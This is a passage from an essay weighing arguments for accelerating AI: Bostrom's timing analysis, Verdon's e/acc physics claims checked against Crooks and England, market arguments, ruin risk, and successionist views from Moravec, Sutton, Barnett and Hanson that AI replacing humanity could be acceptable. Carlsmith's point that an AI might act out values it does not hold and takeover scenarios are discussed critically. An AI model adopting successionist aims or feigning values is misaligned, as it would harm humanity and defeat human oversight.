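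Bostrom thinks people undervalue a long life because they associate old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People close to death seem to value staying alive more than others expect. But the patients were choosing between certain outcomes, so their answers don't show that they would risk an early death to gain centuries.

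Jan Kulveit, another critic on LessWrong, wrote that besides long and healthy lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children is a reason to wait, but he thinks concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry and that the two may roughly cancel out. He also suggested that AI could explain the world to people, who already rely on many devices they don't understand. He deferred the wish for the world not to end to a separate study of existential risk, which he might not write.

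That wish is the hardest to leave out, because people alive now hold it. A grandmother who wants her family to continue for centuries has an interest in the future even if her unborn descendants have none. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, and most of the people Schubert and his colleagues surveyed didn't judge extinction uniquely bad. But people who care less about future generations can still care whether there are any.

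### Quoting the paper without its limits

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His critics doubt the disclaimer will make much difference. Kulveit expected people to repeat the surgery comparison and the nautical slogan as vague support for acceleration, and to retreat to the narrow calculation when anyone objected. Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

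Bostrom's wording does invite some of this. He writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, but that is true only if future generations don't count. In the copy on his website he says it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the LessWrong copy he says only that this "becomes plausible". The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* reprinted without comment, mentions the person-affecting view but not the warning about policy. When Kulveit raised the danger of misuse, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible. He said he had no particular talent for staying "on message", and trying much harder might remove whatever value his work had.

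## Trust in markets, evolution and physics

Bostrom tried to calculate the best date for launching superintelligence. Effective accelerationists doubt that any person or government could choose such a date well, and they think nobody needs to. They point out that evolution and markets have produced remarkable results without anyone in charge, and they believe physics gives a reason to expect more such results.

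### The argument in the e/acc notes

Verdon set out this reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that he posted in 2022 as Beff Jezos and described as quickly put together. He starts with the origin of life, writing that when energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and it rises when energy spreads out as heat. Verdon claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing and converting free energy.

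Verdon sees everything that came later as a continuation of the same process. Living things that copy themselves use up more free energy, so evolution is a special case. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, because it lets an animal notice patterns that help it find resources. People then form larger "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, which compete with each other, and capitalism sends resources to those useful to civilisation. He concludes that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea he credits to Nick Land.

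Verdon also argues against planning. He thinks variety helps a society adapt, citing a theorem from evolutionary biology, and that planners tend to suppress it because it makes society harder to control. He adds that planners see only part of what is happening, and that information gets less accurate as it moves up a hierarchy. He thinks even total surveillance wouldn't help them much, because they would still rely on models simple enough for people to understand, while society is chaotic, so tiny differences can grow into huge ones. He concludes that people should let the market discover what a new technology is good for. He asks them to have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and to speed it up, which he calls following the "will of the universe".

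Someone can reject the physics and still agree with what he writes about planners, so the two parts need separate tests.

### What Crooks and England derived

Verdon takes his physics from Jeremy England, who developed the idea of "dissipative adaptation" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England relied on a result that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in 1999 in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*.

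The result explains why some films look absurd when someone plays them backwards. A billiard ball rolls to a stop and slightly warms the table. In the reversed film, the atoms of the cloth all happen to push together and set the ball moving. Newton's laws allow this, but it is fantastically unlikely. The Crooks relation gives the exact odds for any path that a system takes:

P(forward path) / P(reverse path) = e^(Q/kT)

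Here Q is the heat that the system gives to its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A molecular process that releases heat of 10 kT is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball releases more than 10^19 kT as it rolls to a stop. The relation holds however violently the system is driven, provided that the surroundings stay at a steady temperature and the microscopic motion meets some standard conditions. But it gives only the likelihood of a process relative to its reverse, not how soon the process will start.

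England (2012) first applied this idea to things that copy themselves, deriving the minimum heat that copying must release in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*. In the simplest form of this limit, making one copy must produce total entropy of at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each individual copies itself and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients. If copying happens 1,000 times as often as the reverse, the minimum is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 in units of Boltzmann's constant. Because this is only a minimum, one bacterium could release far more heat than another without growing any faster.

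Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general physics but argues that the formula doesn't set even this minimum for real populations. If each copy had a fixed chance of turning back into its ingredients, the entropy needed for each new copy in a population of n would be at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. With the same numbers as before, this is 6.9 for a single individual and about 20.7 for a million. The minimum would rise without limit as the population grew, but making a copy releases only a finite amount of heat. Moreover, real bacteria die by breaking down into waste through other reactions rather than by reversing division, and Kolchinsky finds no universal law connecting the heat released by growth to the rate of that kind of decay.

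Verdon relies more on a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two outcomes, B or C, is more likely when an outside force drives a system that starts in state A. Simplifying their notation, the answer is

ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(B) / R(C)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where Δ means B's value minus C's. The four terms measure different things:

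- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. Disordered outcomes have more of them, so they are more likely.
- R is the chance of getting back to A if someone runs the driving force in reverse. It is low when high energy barriers stand in the way, and those barriers make the outcome harder to reach in the first place.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by kT.
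- Φ measures how much that heat varies between different paths. Outcomes that release heat unreliably are less likely.

Verdon's phrase "exponentially favors" comes from Ψ. If B releases 5 kT more heat than C and everything else is equal, B is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as C. But everything else is rarely equal, and if B's chance of return is also lower than C's by a factor of e^8, the exponents sum to 5 − 8 = −3, making C about 20 times as likely as B.

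Perunov and colleagues write that their theory does not predict that systems will maximise average heat alone, because a driven system can produce plenty of heat by going round in circles without turning into anything new. The formula also counts heat released while the outcome forms, so a structure may have absorbed energy in the past but no longer be good at it. In a 2015 paper quoted in the comments on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, England gave the example of a wine glass that absorbs sound. The most likely result may be a heap of broken glass instead of a glass that keeps ringing, so heat release may not always increase.

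England was bolder with journalists, saying in a Quanta article reprinted by Scientific American that life should be "as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". His group later tested the idea in computer simulations. According to MIT News, *Wired* reported that the results seemed to support the idea but that the implications for real life "remain speculative". *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) still described the concept as somewhat controversial. None of this work addressed whether companies should build AI quickly.

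### From a driven system to the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* examines whether England's theory can support what Verdon builds on it. The post finds no mistake in the derivation but questions whether it predicts much. The theory applies to a system, such as a dish of bacteria under a lamp, that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside source supplies useful energy. That includes the Earth, which gets sunlight, but not the universe as a whole, because nothing outside it supplies energy, as far as anyone knows. The theory therefore can't reveal a "will of the universe".

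Even the Earth is an awkward example for the theory, because sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare ground. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it turns about as much sunlight into heat, yet nothing lives there. Whether life appears depends on the chemistry, which researchers still have to work out in the usual way.

Some readers thought this was too harsh. One commented that a tree probably does turn more sunlight into heat than bare soil, and that a good seed in good soil will almost certainly grow. Another suggested that the theory might predict complex structures in some small regions even if it doesn't predict them across the whole planet. Both could be right, but a tendency limited to certain places would not amount to a will of the universe.

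Black holes are a bigger problem for anyone who treats entropy as the goal. They contain vastly more of it than all the stars, let alone living things. Suppose a civilisation that used the entire light output of the Milky Way stopped two small black holes from merging to protect an inhabited planet. It would prevent more entropy than it could produce in several times the present age of the universe. If the purpose of civilisation were to produce entropy, saving that planet would be terribly wrong.

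The physics also doesn't support going faster. Thermodynamics can show which way a change will tend to go, but how quickly it happens is a matter of kinetics. A sheet of paper in air would release heat by burning, yet it can sit in a library for centuries. Even if physics guaranteed a civilisation that spans the galaxy, the guarantee would hold whether people built superintelligence in 2030 or 2130.

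### Selection favours what spreads

The theorem Verdon cites is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist Ronald Fisher named and published in 1930. Fitness means the number of surviving offspring an individual has. In the simplest case, where offspring exactly resemble their parents, a population's average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness, which measures how widely individuals differ, divided by the average fitness.

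Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has 1.2. The average is 1.1, and each half differs from it by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The fitter half leaves more offspring and makes up about 54.5 per cent of the next generation, which raises the average to about 1.109. The increase is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, which matches the theorem. If everyone had the same fitness, the variance would be zero and the average would not rise.

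This supports Verdon's claim that a population without variety can't adapt, but it doesn't show that more variety is always better. If the weaker half had a fitness of 0.8 instead of 1.0, the variance would be four times as large and the average would rise more than four times as fast. But it would rise from 1.0 to only 1.04, so the more varied population would still be less fit on average. Selection also uses up variety as the fitter type takes over, and most new mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

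Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes while the environment stays the same. But an organism's environment includes other organisms, which also evolve. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall mainly to avoid each other's shade. If they were all half as tall, they would get about as much light and need much less wood, but any tree that grew taller than the rest would have an advantage. Competition can therefore reward each individual for something that makes them all worse off, as a race between AI companies might.

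Evolution also favours things that hardly anyone would call good. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, because the mothers then become fertile sooner. Viruses and tapeworms survive and reproduce very successfully. If AI systems competed for computing power and money, selection would favour the ones that were good at getting them, which might or might not be systems that anyone would want.

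Verdon tries to rule out one such result, a takeover by unconscious "zombie" intelligences, by saying they will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious ones. This claim matters a great deal to his argument, because he has no particular loyalty to biological life and wants consciousness to spread to the stars. But he gives no evidence for it, and earlier in the notes he only proposes that consciousness appears once intelligence gets large enough.

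He could argue that evolution gave animals consciousness because it was useful. That may be true of brains, but engineers often get the same results in other ways. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without flapping their wings. England's work doesn't support the argument either. According to Orbiter's *How Do You Say “Life” in Physics?*, England avoids the word "consciousness" because he considers it too loaded. Even if conscious machines did win, they might be miserable or not care about anyone else.

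### From what happens to what should happen

Even if Verdon were right about all the science, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. "Societies that use more energy tend to spread" is a claim about what happens. To conclude that people ought to spread such a society, Verdon also has to claim that its spreading would be good. Physics can't establish that claim, though he may well be able to defend it on other grounds.

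A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a woman whose doctor could treat her cancer but refuses. He tells her that her death is the will of the universe and explains how the nitrogen in her body will feed younger living things. Everything he says about nitrogen could be correct, but it wouldn't justify refusing to treat her. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before growing up. That was a strong natural tendency, and almost everyone is glad that people resisted it.

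It is odd to urge people to assist a law of nature, since a law such as gravity operates whether or not anyone supports it. If the universe made ever greater civilisations inevitable, nobody would need to start a movement for them. But if people can still prevent them, the tendency isn't strong enough to settle what people should do.

Some defenders of e/acc answer that values evolve too. Cultures pass on their ideas of right and wrong, and cultures that value growth will outlast those that don't, so people will eventually believe they ought to do what makes a society grow. This might correctly predict what people will believe, but it doesn't show that they will be right. If a cruel empire conquered the world and taught every child to admire it, their admiration wouldn't make the conquest right. The defenders are right that a society must survive to achieve anything else, but that is a reason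 to want enough growth to survive, and equally a reason to avoid extinction.

Verdon's business shows why energy use is a poor measure of success. In October 2025 Extropic, the chip company he founded, announced hardware that uses random electrical noise to do calculations. Its researchers estimated that such chips could run a simple image-generating program with about 10,000 times less energy than ordinary graphics processors. The estimate came from modelling and may not hold for larger programs, but the promised saving appeals to customers because they want the pictures and have to pay for the electricity. Verdon could reply that total energy use may still rise, because people do much more computing when it gets cheaper, but they would still be buying it for what it does.

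### Hayek's argument about knowledge

One can defend markets without this physics, as Friedrich Hayek did in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on belongs to particular people in particular places, such as a shipper who knows which boat will leave half empty next week. No planning office could collect all of it, and much would be out of date by the time it arrived.

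Hayek used tin as an example. If a mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal, the price rises and tin users all over the world start using less of it. Hardly any of them need to know what happened, because the price is all the information they need to act. The higher price also encourages people with other metals to offer a substitute.

This is a very good argument about most uses of AI. No official in Washington knows what a translator in Nairobi or a dairy farmer in Wales could do with a language model, and an office that had to approve each use in advance would prevent many useful ones. Postrel's case for dynamism rests on the same idea.

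But prices don't include harm to people who are neither buying nor selling. Hayek acknowledged this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he mentioned factory smoke as a harm that prices fail to control and wrote that competition was compatible with bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours. An AI catastrophe would be a far larger harm of this kind. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is only $1 billion. The market would give them about a hundredth of the incentive they should have to be careful.

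Verdon's point about chaos is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago six weeks from now, but builders there can still put up roofs that withstand the snow. Governments can likewise limit a danger without predicting everything society will do, as they did when they took lead out of petrol. And if society is too chaotic for planners to predict, it should also be too chaotic for Verdon to predict that competition will lead to a greater civilisation. He can say that markets don't need predictions because they correct their mistakes as they go, which is usually true as long as people survive those mistakes.

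### Mistakes that nobody survives

Postrel and Verdon both rely on trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors. When a restaurant fails, the owner may lose her savings, but her customers can eat somewhere else.

Suppose instead that each round of some strategy carries a 5 per cent chance of ruin, meaning a loss that ends the game. The chance of surviving 50 rounds is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 per cent. This risk can be hard to see in an average. If everyone who survives a round becomes 20 per cent richer, average wealth grows by 14 per cent a round, because 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. After 50 rounds, average wealth is about 700 times its starting level, but about 92 per cent of players have nothing and the other 8 per cent each have about 9,100 times what they started with.

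An investor who backs 1,000 separate companies might welcome such odds, because the 77 or so that survived would cover the losses on the rest. Humanity has only one world, so it can't spread the risk this way. Competition can add to the danger when one company's mistake could ruin everyone. If 100 developers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent.

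Evolution is the best example of an undirected process that has kept going despite failure. It has lasted nearly four billion years, even though well over 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, because some species always survived. Humans have less reason to trust it than its long history suggests, since it could continue after they went extinct.

The 8 per cent figure assumes that the risk stays the same, and accelerationists can fairly object that people learn. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved after every round, the chance of surviving 50 rounds would be about 90 per cent. The risk from AI will fall like this only if developers learn faster than more capable models bring new dangers. Slower development could help if developers used the time to make each round safer. If they cut a constant risk from 5 to 1 per cent a round, the chance of surviving 50 rounds would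 rise from 8 to about 61 per cent.

### When central control fails

The best accelerationist reply is that control can also end in ruin. Verdon writes that top-down control can't cope with the corruption of "root nodes", meaning the people at the top of the hierarchy. If one authority decided who could build AI anywhere in the world, a tyrant who captured it could use AI to stay in power for good. An honest authority could also make the same mistake everywhere at once, and people might never find out because no country would be doing things differently.

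China's Great Leap Forward shows how this can happen. From 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests because their superiors demanded them. The government took grain on the basis of the false figures, and tens of millions of people starved. This is a very good example of Verdon's point that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy. China was eventually able to change course, partly because its leaders could see other countries doing better, but a world government would have no other countries to compare itself with.

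If a global authority had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 39 per cent. Someone who wants such an authority in order to prevent extinction has to show that it would reduce the risk of extinction by enough to justify the risk of tyranny. People who worry about AI often treat market failure as a sufficient argument for control, but they need to compare it with the ways control can fail.

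Most proposals involve far less control than this. A law that makes companies test their largest models and pay for outside auditors leaves millions of other people free to experiment, and different countries can try different versions of it. Hayek himself distinguished general rules that everyone knows in advance from an official's power to direct particular people. Such rules can still be bad, for instance if they protect large companies from new competitors, as Sacks fears, but people can repeal them. The programmer Vitalik Buterin proposes avoiding both kinds of ruin by speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular, an approach he calls d/acc.

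Leaving AI to the market also doesn't guarantee that power will stay dispersed. If the first company to build an obedient superintelligence could use it to outcompete everyone else, an unplanned race would end with one company in control. Verdon's objections to central planners would then apply to that company, and voters couldn't remove its owners.

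## Whether the future must belong to humans

Verdon wants consciousness to spread to the stars and doesn't much mind whether it has human bodies. Some people would accept a future with no humans. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a hostile 2026 post on LessWrong, credits the name to Andrew Critch and describes two forms of the view. "Control" successionists think AI should steer the future instead of people. "Experiential" successionists think a universe where only AIs had experiences could be as good as one with people in it, or better. Someone may want AI to govern without wanting it to replace people, such as a citizen who wants incorruptible machines to run the government and her grandchildren to live under it.

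### Indifference, approval and impartiality

In an essay for the think tank FAI, Samuel Hammond quotes Nick Land's line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land has welcomed this prospect, but Hammond explains that whether the outcome is good is irrelevant to Land's theory. This indifference can't support acceleration, because if it doesn't matter what happens to people, there is no reason to make it happen sooner.

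Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, approved of machines succeeding humans. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described future machines as humanity's descendants. They would work for people at first and then seek their own fortunes, while people faded away like aged parents. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, holds a similar view. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. Hammond credits Sutton with a passage about machines as "mind children", but it seems to be a passage by Moravec that Sutton quoted in a talk.

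Comparing humans to the parents of AI makes extinction sound gentler than it might be. Parents grow old and die whatever their children do, but humanity has no natural lifespan. It would disappear only if something killed people or they stopped having children. Machines could settle other planets while people stayed on this one, so someone can be proud of the machines without accepting human extinction.

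The podcaster Daniel Faggella wants people to build a "Worthy Successor" and dismisses lasting human rule as a fantasy about an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He says the successor should increase what he calls "potentia". The LessWrong critic suspects that any such abstract goal will turn out absurd when someone maximises it. For example, complexity, on one standard definition, is greatest in random noise. A reader defended Faggella, saying he was asking what kind of process should shape the future and hadn't assumed that AIs must replace people. But if only some successors would be worthy, people need time to find out which, and they would have very little of it in a race.

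Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate most work, has argued from utilitarianism, which values well-being equally no matter whose it is. He points out that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, would leave the AIs behind. If AIs can be happy, or have preferences that count, utilitarians have no general reason to prefer human values to theirs. AIs might also become far more numerous than people. He doesn't think AIs would have to be very kind to treat other beings better than humans do, since humans run factory farms.

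Barnett's point weakens the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed, but perhaps not by enough to overturn it. Suppose a future run by AIs that had seized power would be worth 90 per cent as much as a human one. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would then save a thousandth of the future's value, instead of the hundredth it would save if the AIs' future were worthless. If the future lasts a billion years, that would still justify a delay of a million years. Utilitarians who can influence the distant future should therefore put safety first unless they think the AIs' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better.

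Barnett doubts that anyone can predictably influence the distant future, so he suggests comparing nearer effects. Safety research makes AIs more likely to treat people alive today well, while acceleration brings those people new technology sooner, and he doesn't find that the first benefit clearly outweighs the second. Bostrom makes much the same comparison in his surgery model, and often finds that waiting is better.

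### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at the same university as Cowen, has made the most developed case that people should worry less about being succeeded. He argues that humans can grow up with very different values, as anthropologists have shown, and that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years. He thinks that pace will probably become more than 50 times as fast within a century or so, so that a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. He concludes that our descendants would soon seem alien to us even if nobody built advanced AI. Some of them might arrive while we were still alive, and they would be more powerful than we are.

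Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases Hanson's debates with Katja Grace, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson about whether the future must belong to humans. Hanson lists changes that would have upset many people in the ancient world. Their descendants stopped worshipping their gods, lost respect for elders, talked back to authority and put romance ahead of duty to family. He thinks people's attitudes changed in response to changes in the world, and rarely because of arguments.

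Hanson then compares this future with the one that frightens many people, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He names three main differences. The new minds are made of metal instead of flesh, the change comes faster, and one AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it has surpassed. He finds the speed implausible and doubts that the material matters much. One reader complained that his list left out the death of all humans.

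Hanson concludes that most fear of AI is fear of the future, which people normally avoid by dismissing strange predictions as science fiction. Chatbots made one strange future easy to believe in. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that some of the fear is probably prejudice, because "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". This may be true of many people, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky very well, since he once longed for superintelligence and would still welcome changes that horrify most people.

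Hanson also thinks prejudice against AI serves no evolutionary purpose. People who favour their family or region help to spread their own genes or ideas, and he calls such groups "fertile factions". Someone who kept everyone on Earth so that "Earth humans" would never lose to "space humans" would spread nothing and give up the chance of a much larger family. Hanson thinks favouring humans over AIs is a similar mistake, because AIs could carry human ideas and institutions to places humans may never reach.

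Hanson fears drifting values less than what it would take to stop them from drifting. He thinks that would require something like a world government, which might then forbid any change it disliked, and humanity would stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He also thinks people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world if they had seen them coming, as he believes they did with nuclear power. In his view, progress happened partly because people couldn't foresee those changes.

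Cowen says nobody can foresee where AI leads. Hanson thinks people can foresee enough to be repelled, and worries that they will act on what they foresee. His argument is in some ways more honest than Cowen's, but it is very hard to make to voters. If AI progress depends on the public not understanding where it leads, the public can hardly have agreed to it.

### Loving descendants one can't approve of

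Lantz designed *Universal Paperclips*, a computer game in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Such an AI is a standard example of a powerful machine with a pointless goal. The player's final enemies are the Drifters, copies of the AI that have developed different values. Lantz says that if the game has a hero, it is the Drifters, because they remain open to change.

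He also calls Hanson "our Nietzsche", although he admits that Hanson is a cheerful economist who writes plainly. He likens the debates to Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals*, which explains moral values by their history instead of accepting them as eternal truths. Both writers ask readers to stop treating their own values as the standard for judging everything, which in Hanson's case would mean loving descendants they can't approve of.

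Mowshowitz asked how far this love should go. He said a grandfather might be sad if his grandchildren wasted their inheritance, but some things they did could make him wish they had never been born. Hanson replied that he would regret AI only if he would have preferred humanity to live a while longer and then go extinct. He found such judgements very hard to make, but admitted that a vast, uniform future with no complexity would disappoint him, since most of the universe already looks like that.

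Parents often do something like what Hanson asks, as when a devout mother goes on loving a son who has left her church. But she knows her son, and he doesn't threaten her life. Nobody has met the AIs of 2300, so nobody can yet tell whether love or horror is the right response to them.

Successionism can also be comforting. Kulveit (2025), in *The memetics of AI successionism*, suggests that it spreads because it relieves a painful conflict in people who build AI and suspect that it might end humanity. They want to be heroes, and successionism lets them believe they are. A reader wondered whether being nearly certain of doom is comforting too, since nobody can blame you for losing a fight you couldn't have won. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither shows whether AI ought to replace humans.

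### How alien AI would be

Hanson and his critics disagree partly about how different advanced AI will be from people. He expects companies to sell AIs that fill human jobs, and he thinks the easiest way to make those AIs succeed is to have them act as though they share human values. He expects them to come to hold those values, much as children do under pressure from parents and schools.

Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay on whether people who worry about AI "other" the AIs, meaning treat them as a hostile out-group. He agrees that prejudice against silicon would be wrong, and notes that Yudkowsky and his allies are generally happy to care about digital minds. But he thinks some differences deserve fear. If a man who likes murder gains power, his neighbours aren't bigots for protecting their babies. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from how companies will train AI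 to what AI will value, since an AI might act out values it doesn't hold, as an actor can play a nurse without wanting to heal anyone.

Human descendants would share our biology. Grace suggested in her debate with Hanson that this keeps human values within limits, whereas an AI could value anything. Hanson replied that human cultures vary enormously. They do, but people in nearly all of them love their children, grieve for their friends and dislike pain. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC. AIs don't share our biology, although language models learn from an immense amount of human writing. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a system can learn a great deal about what people want without reliably acting on it.

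Hanson would rather rely on law than on shared values. He says that someone moving abroad should ask whether the country has stable courts and respects property, not whether its people share her values. Aaronson replies that a Jewish person thinking of returning to Europe in the 1930s should have looked at the culture as well as the laws, because the two change together. Carlsmith has a similar doubt, because laws protect people from AIs only while someone can enforce them, and AIs may eventually hold most of the power.

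One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by pointing out that AIs needn't unite against humans. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AIs might likewise compete with each other and form alliances with people. But rivals can also agree to divide what they take from others, as European governments did with Africa in the 1880s.

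Human survival would depend heavily on the law even if everything went as Hanson expects. In *AI is Acceleration*, he predicts that when AIs can do almost all human work, wages will fall to what it costs to keep an AI running, which is far less than a person needs to live on. He therefore advises workers to insure against suddenly losing their jobs. People would then have to live on insurance or investments, and Hanson admits nobody can be sure a rapidly changing society would keep honouring them.

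### Whether strangeness is a loss

The two sides also disagree about what to value. Hanson argues that human values would drift just as far without AI, until our descendants cared about nothing we recognise as good, and he treats this as a reason to relax about AI. Carlsmith thinks that if Hanson is right, anyone who cares whether the future is good has a reason to steer human values too.

Hanson sometimes compares such steering to brainwashing. Carlsmith answers with a story about a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the story doesn't quite fit today's AI, since engineers don't create each model's mind from scratch and their training methods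 raise real worries about brainwashing.

Hanson also says people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values in advance. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because nearly anyone is glad that nobody replaced them. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be equally glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after thinking it over, would have been glad that values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but if he had come to see that it was wrong, he would have been glad that later people abolished it.

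Hanson can't easily use this answer, since he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might have hated our values even after careful thought, and we might hate our descendants' values just as much, so it is unclear why the Greeks' failure to control the future should encourage us. Still, Carlsmith thinks Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort". Trying to control what all future minds care about means claiming a frightening amount of power, and Carlsmith thinks people who work on alignment should feel uneasy about that.

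Hanson asks people who want to preserve human values a good question, which is how much change they could accept. Suppose a woman loves a particular song. She might not mind losing it if people still liked hip-hop, or losing hip-hop if they still liked music, or even losing music if they still enjoyed something complex and skillful. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where she should stop. But she doesn't need an exact boundary to know that a universe of paperclips would be a terrible loss. Hanson has a limit too, since uniformity would disappoint him, but he would accept much more change than Mowshowitz would.

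Lantz thinks worried people could reply more simply that they fear catastrophes more than drift in human values. They are watching for immediate dangers and needn't have any opinion about the distant future. A LessWrong reader made the point more rudely in a comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*. He summarised Hanson's view as being that, since nobody can preserve human values for ever, "we should be pretty ok with being murdered by SquiggleBots in the next decade". Another commenter answered that Hanson expects AIs to start out fairly human-like and to keep much of that inheritance. This is a fair correction, but it means that Hanson can't reassure anyone who doubts that prediction.

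### Consent, consciousness and loyalty

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so AI could replace humans only by "force or trickery". He also thinks people alive today have no right to end humanity on behalf of everyone who might come later. One reader replied that AIs and humans could share the future, which answers the objection but gives up replacement. If people freely chose over many generations to have no more children, there would be no force or trickery, although Kulveit might still say that they were betraying their ancestors.

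Another reader said that humans will soon find a way to destroy themselves anyway, so powerful AI may be the only way to leave any intelligence in the solar system. This argument requires the dangers other than AI to be enormous, and Ord's estimates suggest that they aren't.

Nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious, and Kulveit warns that replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things people don't yet understand. In her debate with Hanson, Grace worried about a future that contained only processes for making a number go up, with nobody enjoying anything. Hanson suggested that companies could cheaply add experience to their AIs, and that customers would pay perhaps 5 per cent more for it. Grace thought customers might prefer servants with no inner life. Hanson also said nobody will ever have physical proof of consciousness, so it's hard to see how buyers could tell whether an AI had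 experience.

Suppose AIs would create ten times as much happiness as humans if they are conscious, and that there is a 20 per cent chance they are. Replacing humans would double the expected amount of happiness, because 0.2 × 10 = 2, but there would be an 80 per cent chance that nobody was left to feel anything. A strict utilitarian should accept this gamble if the only alternative were to keep humans and give up the AIs. In practice, people could keep humanity going while they studied consciousness, or live alongside AIs. The uncertainty is also a reason to treat AIs well, because a future under human control might contain a great deal of suffering if AIs can suffer.

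Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's own species in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who decide that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought the right question for anyone who felt obliged to agree was "Which side are you on?" *Alignment and succession* makes a similar case for "territoriality", the idea that people may protect themselves and their families without first proving that they are the best possible use of their atoms.

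Some readers of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* weren't convinced. One pointed out that AI companies and AIs could claim the same right to pursue their goals. Another felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. When asked whether he would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot, he said he didn't plan to have children, but that present robots weren't generally superior to babies.

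In his debate with Hanson, Aaronson made loyalty easier to defend by distinguishing people who think their group is better and should dominate others from people who only want their group to survive. The people of a small nation can want it to survive without wanting an empire, and humans can likewise refuse to be replaced without claiming the right to rule or mistreat other minds. But if AIs were dangerous, people might be able to survive only by controlling them, which would make it much harder to want survival without dominance.

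### Hanson's answer to his critics

Critics told Hanson that AIs are descendants only in a metaphorical sense, since they have no human DNA. He replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means the word literally. He says that in the general theory of evolution, a thing's descendants are similar things that it causes to exist later and that tend to produce more of the same. Cultures evolve this way without DNA. A novel therefore has descendants if it leads other authors to write similar novels, and a pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction barely qualifies as having them too.

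Robin Hanson thinks evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. In his view, advanced AIs deserve indulgence more than pebbles do because they inherit nearly all the human culture they can and may spread very widely. He also fears that humans are in trouble without them. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that kept past civilisations strong.

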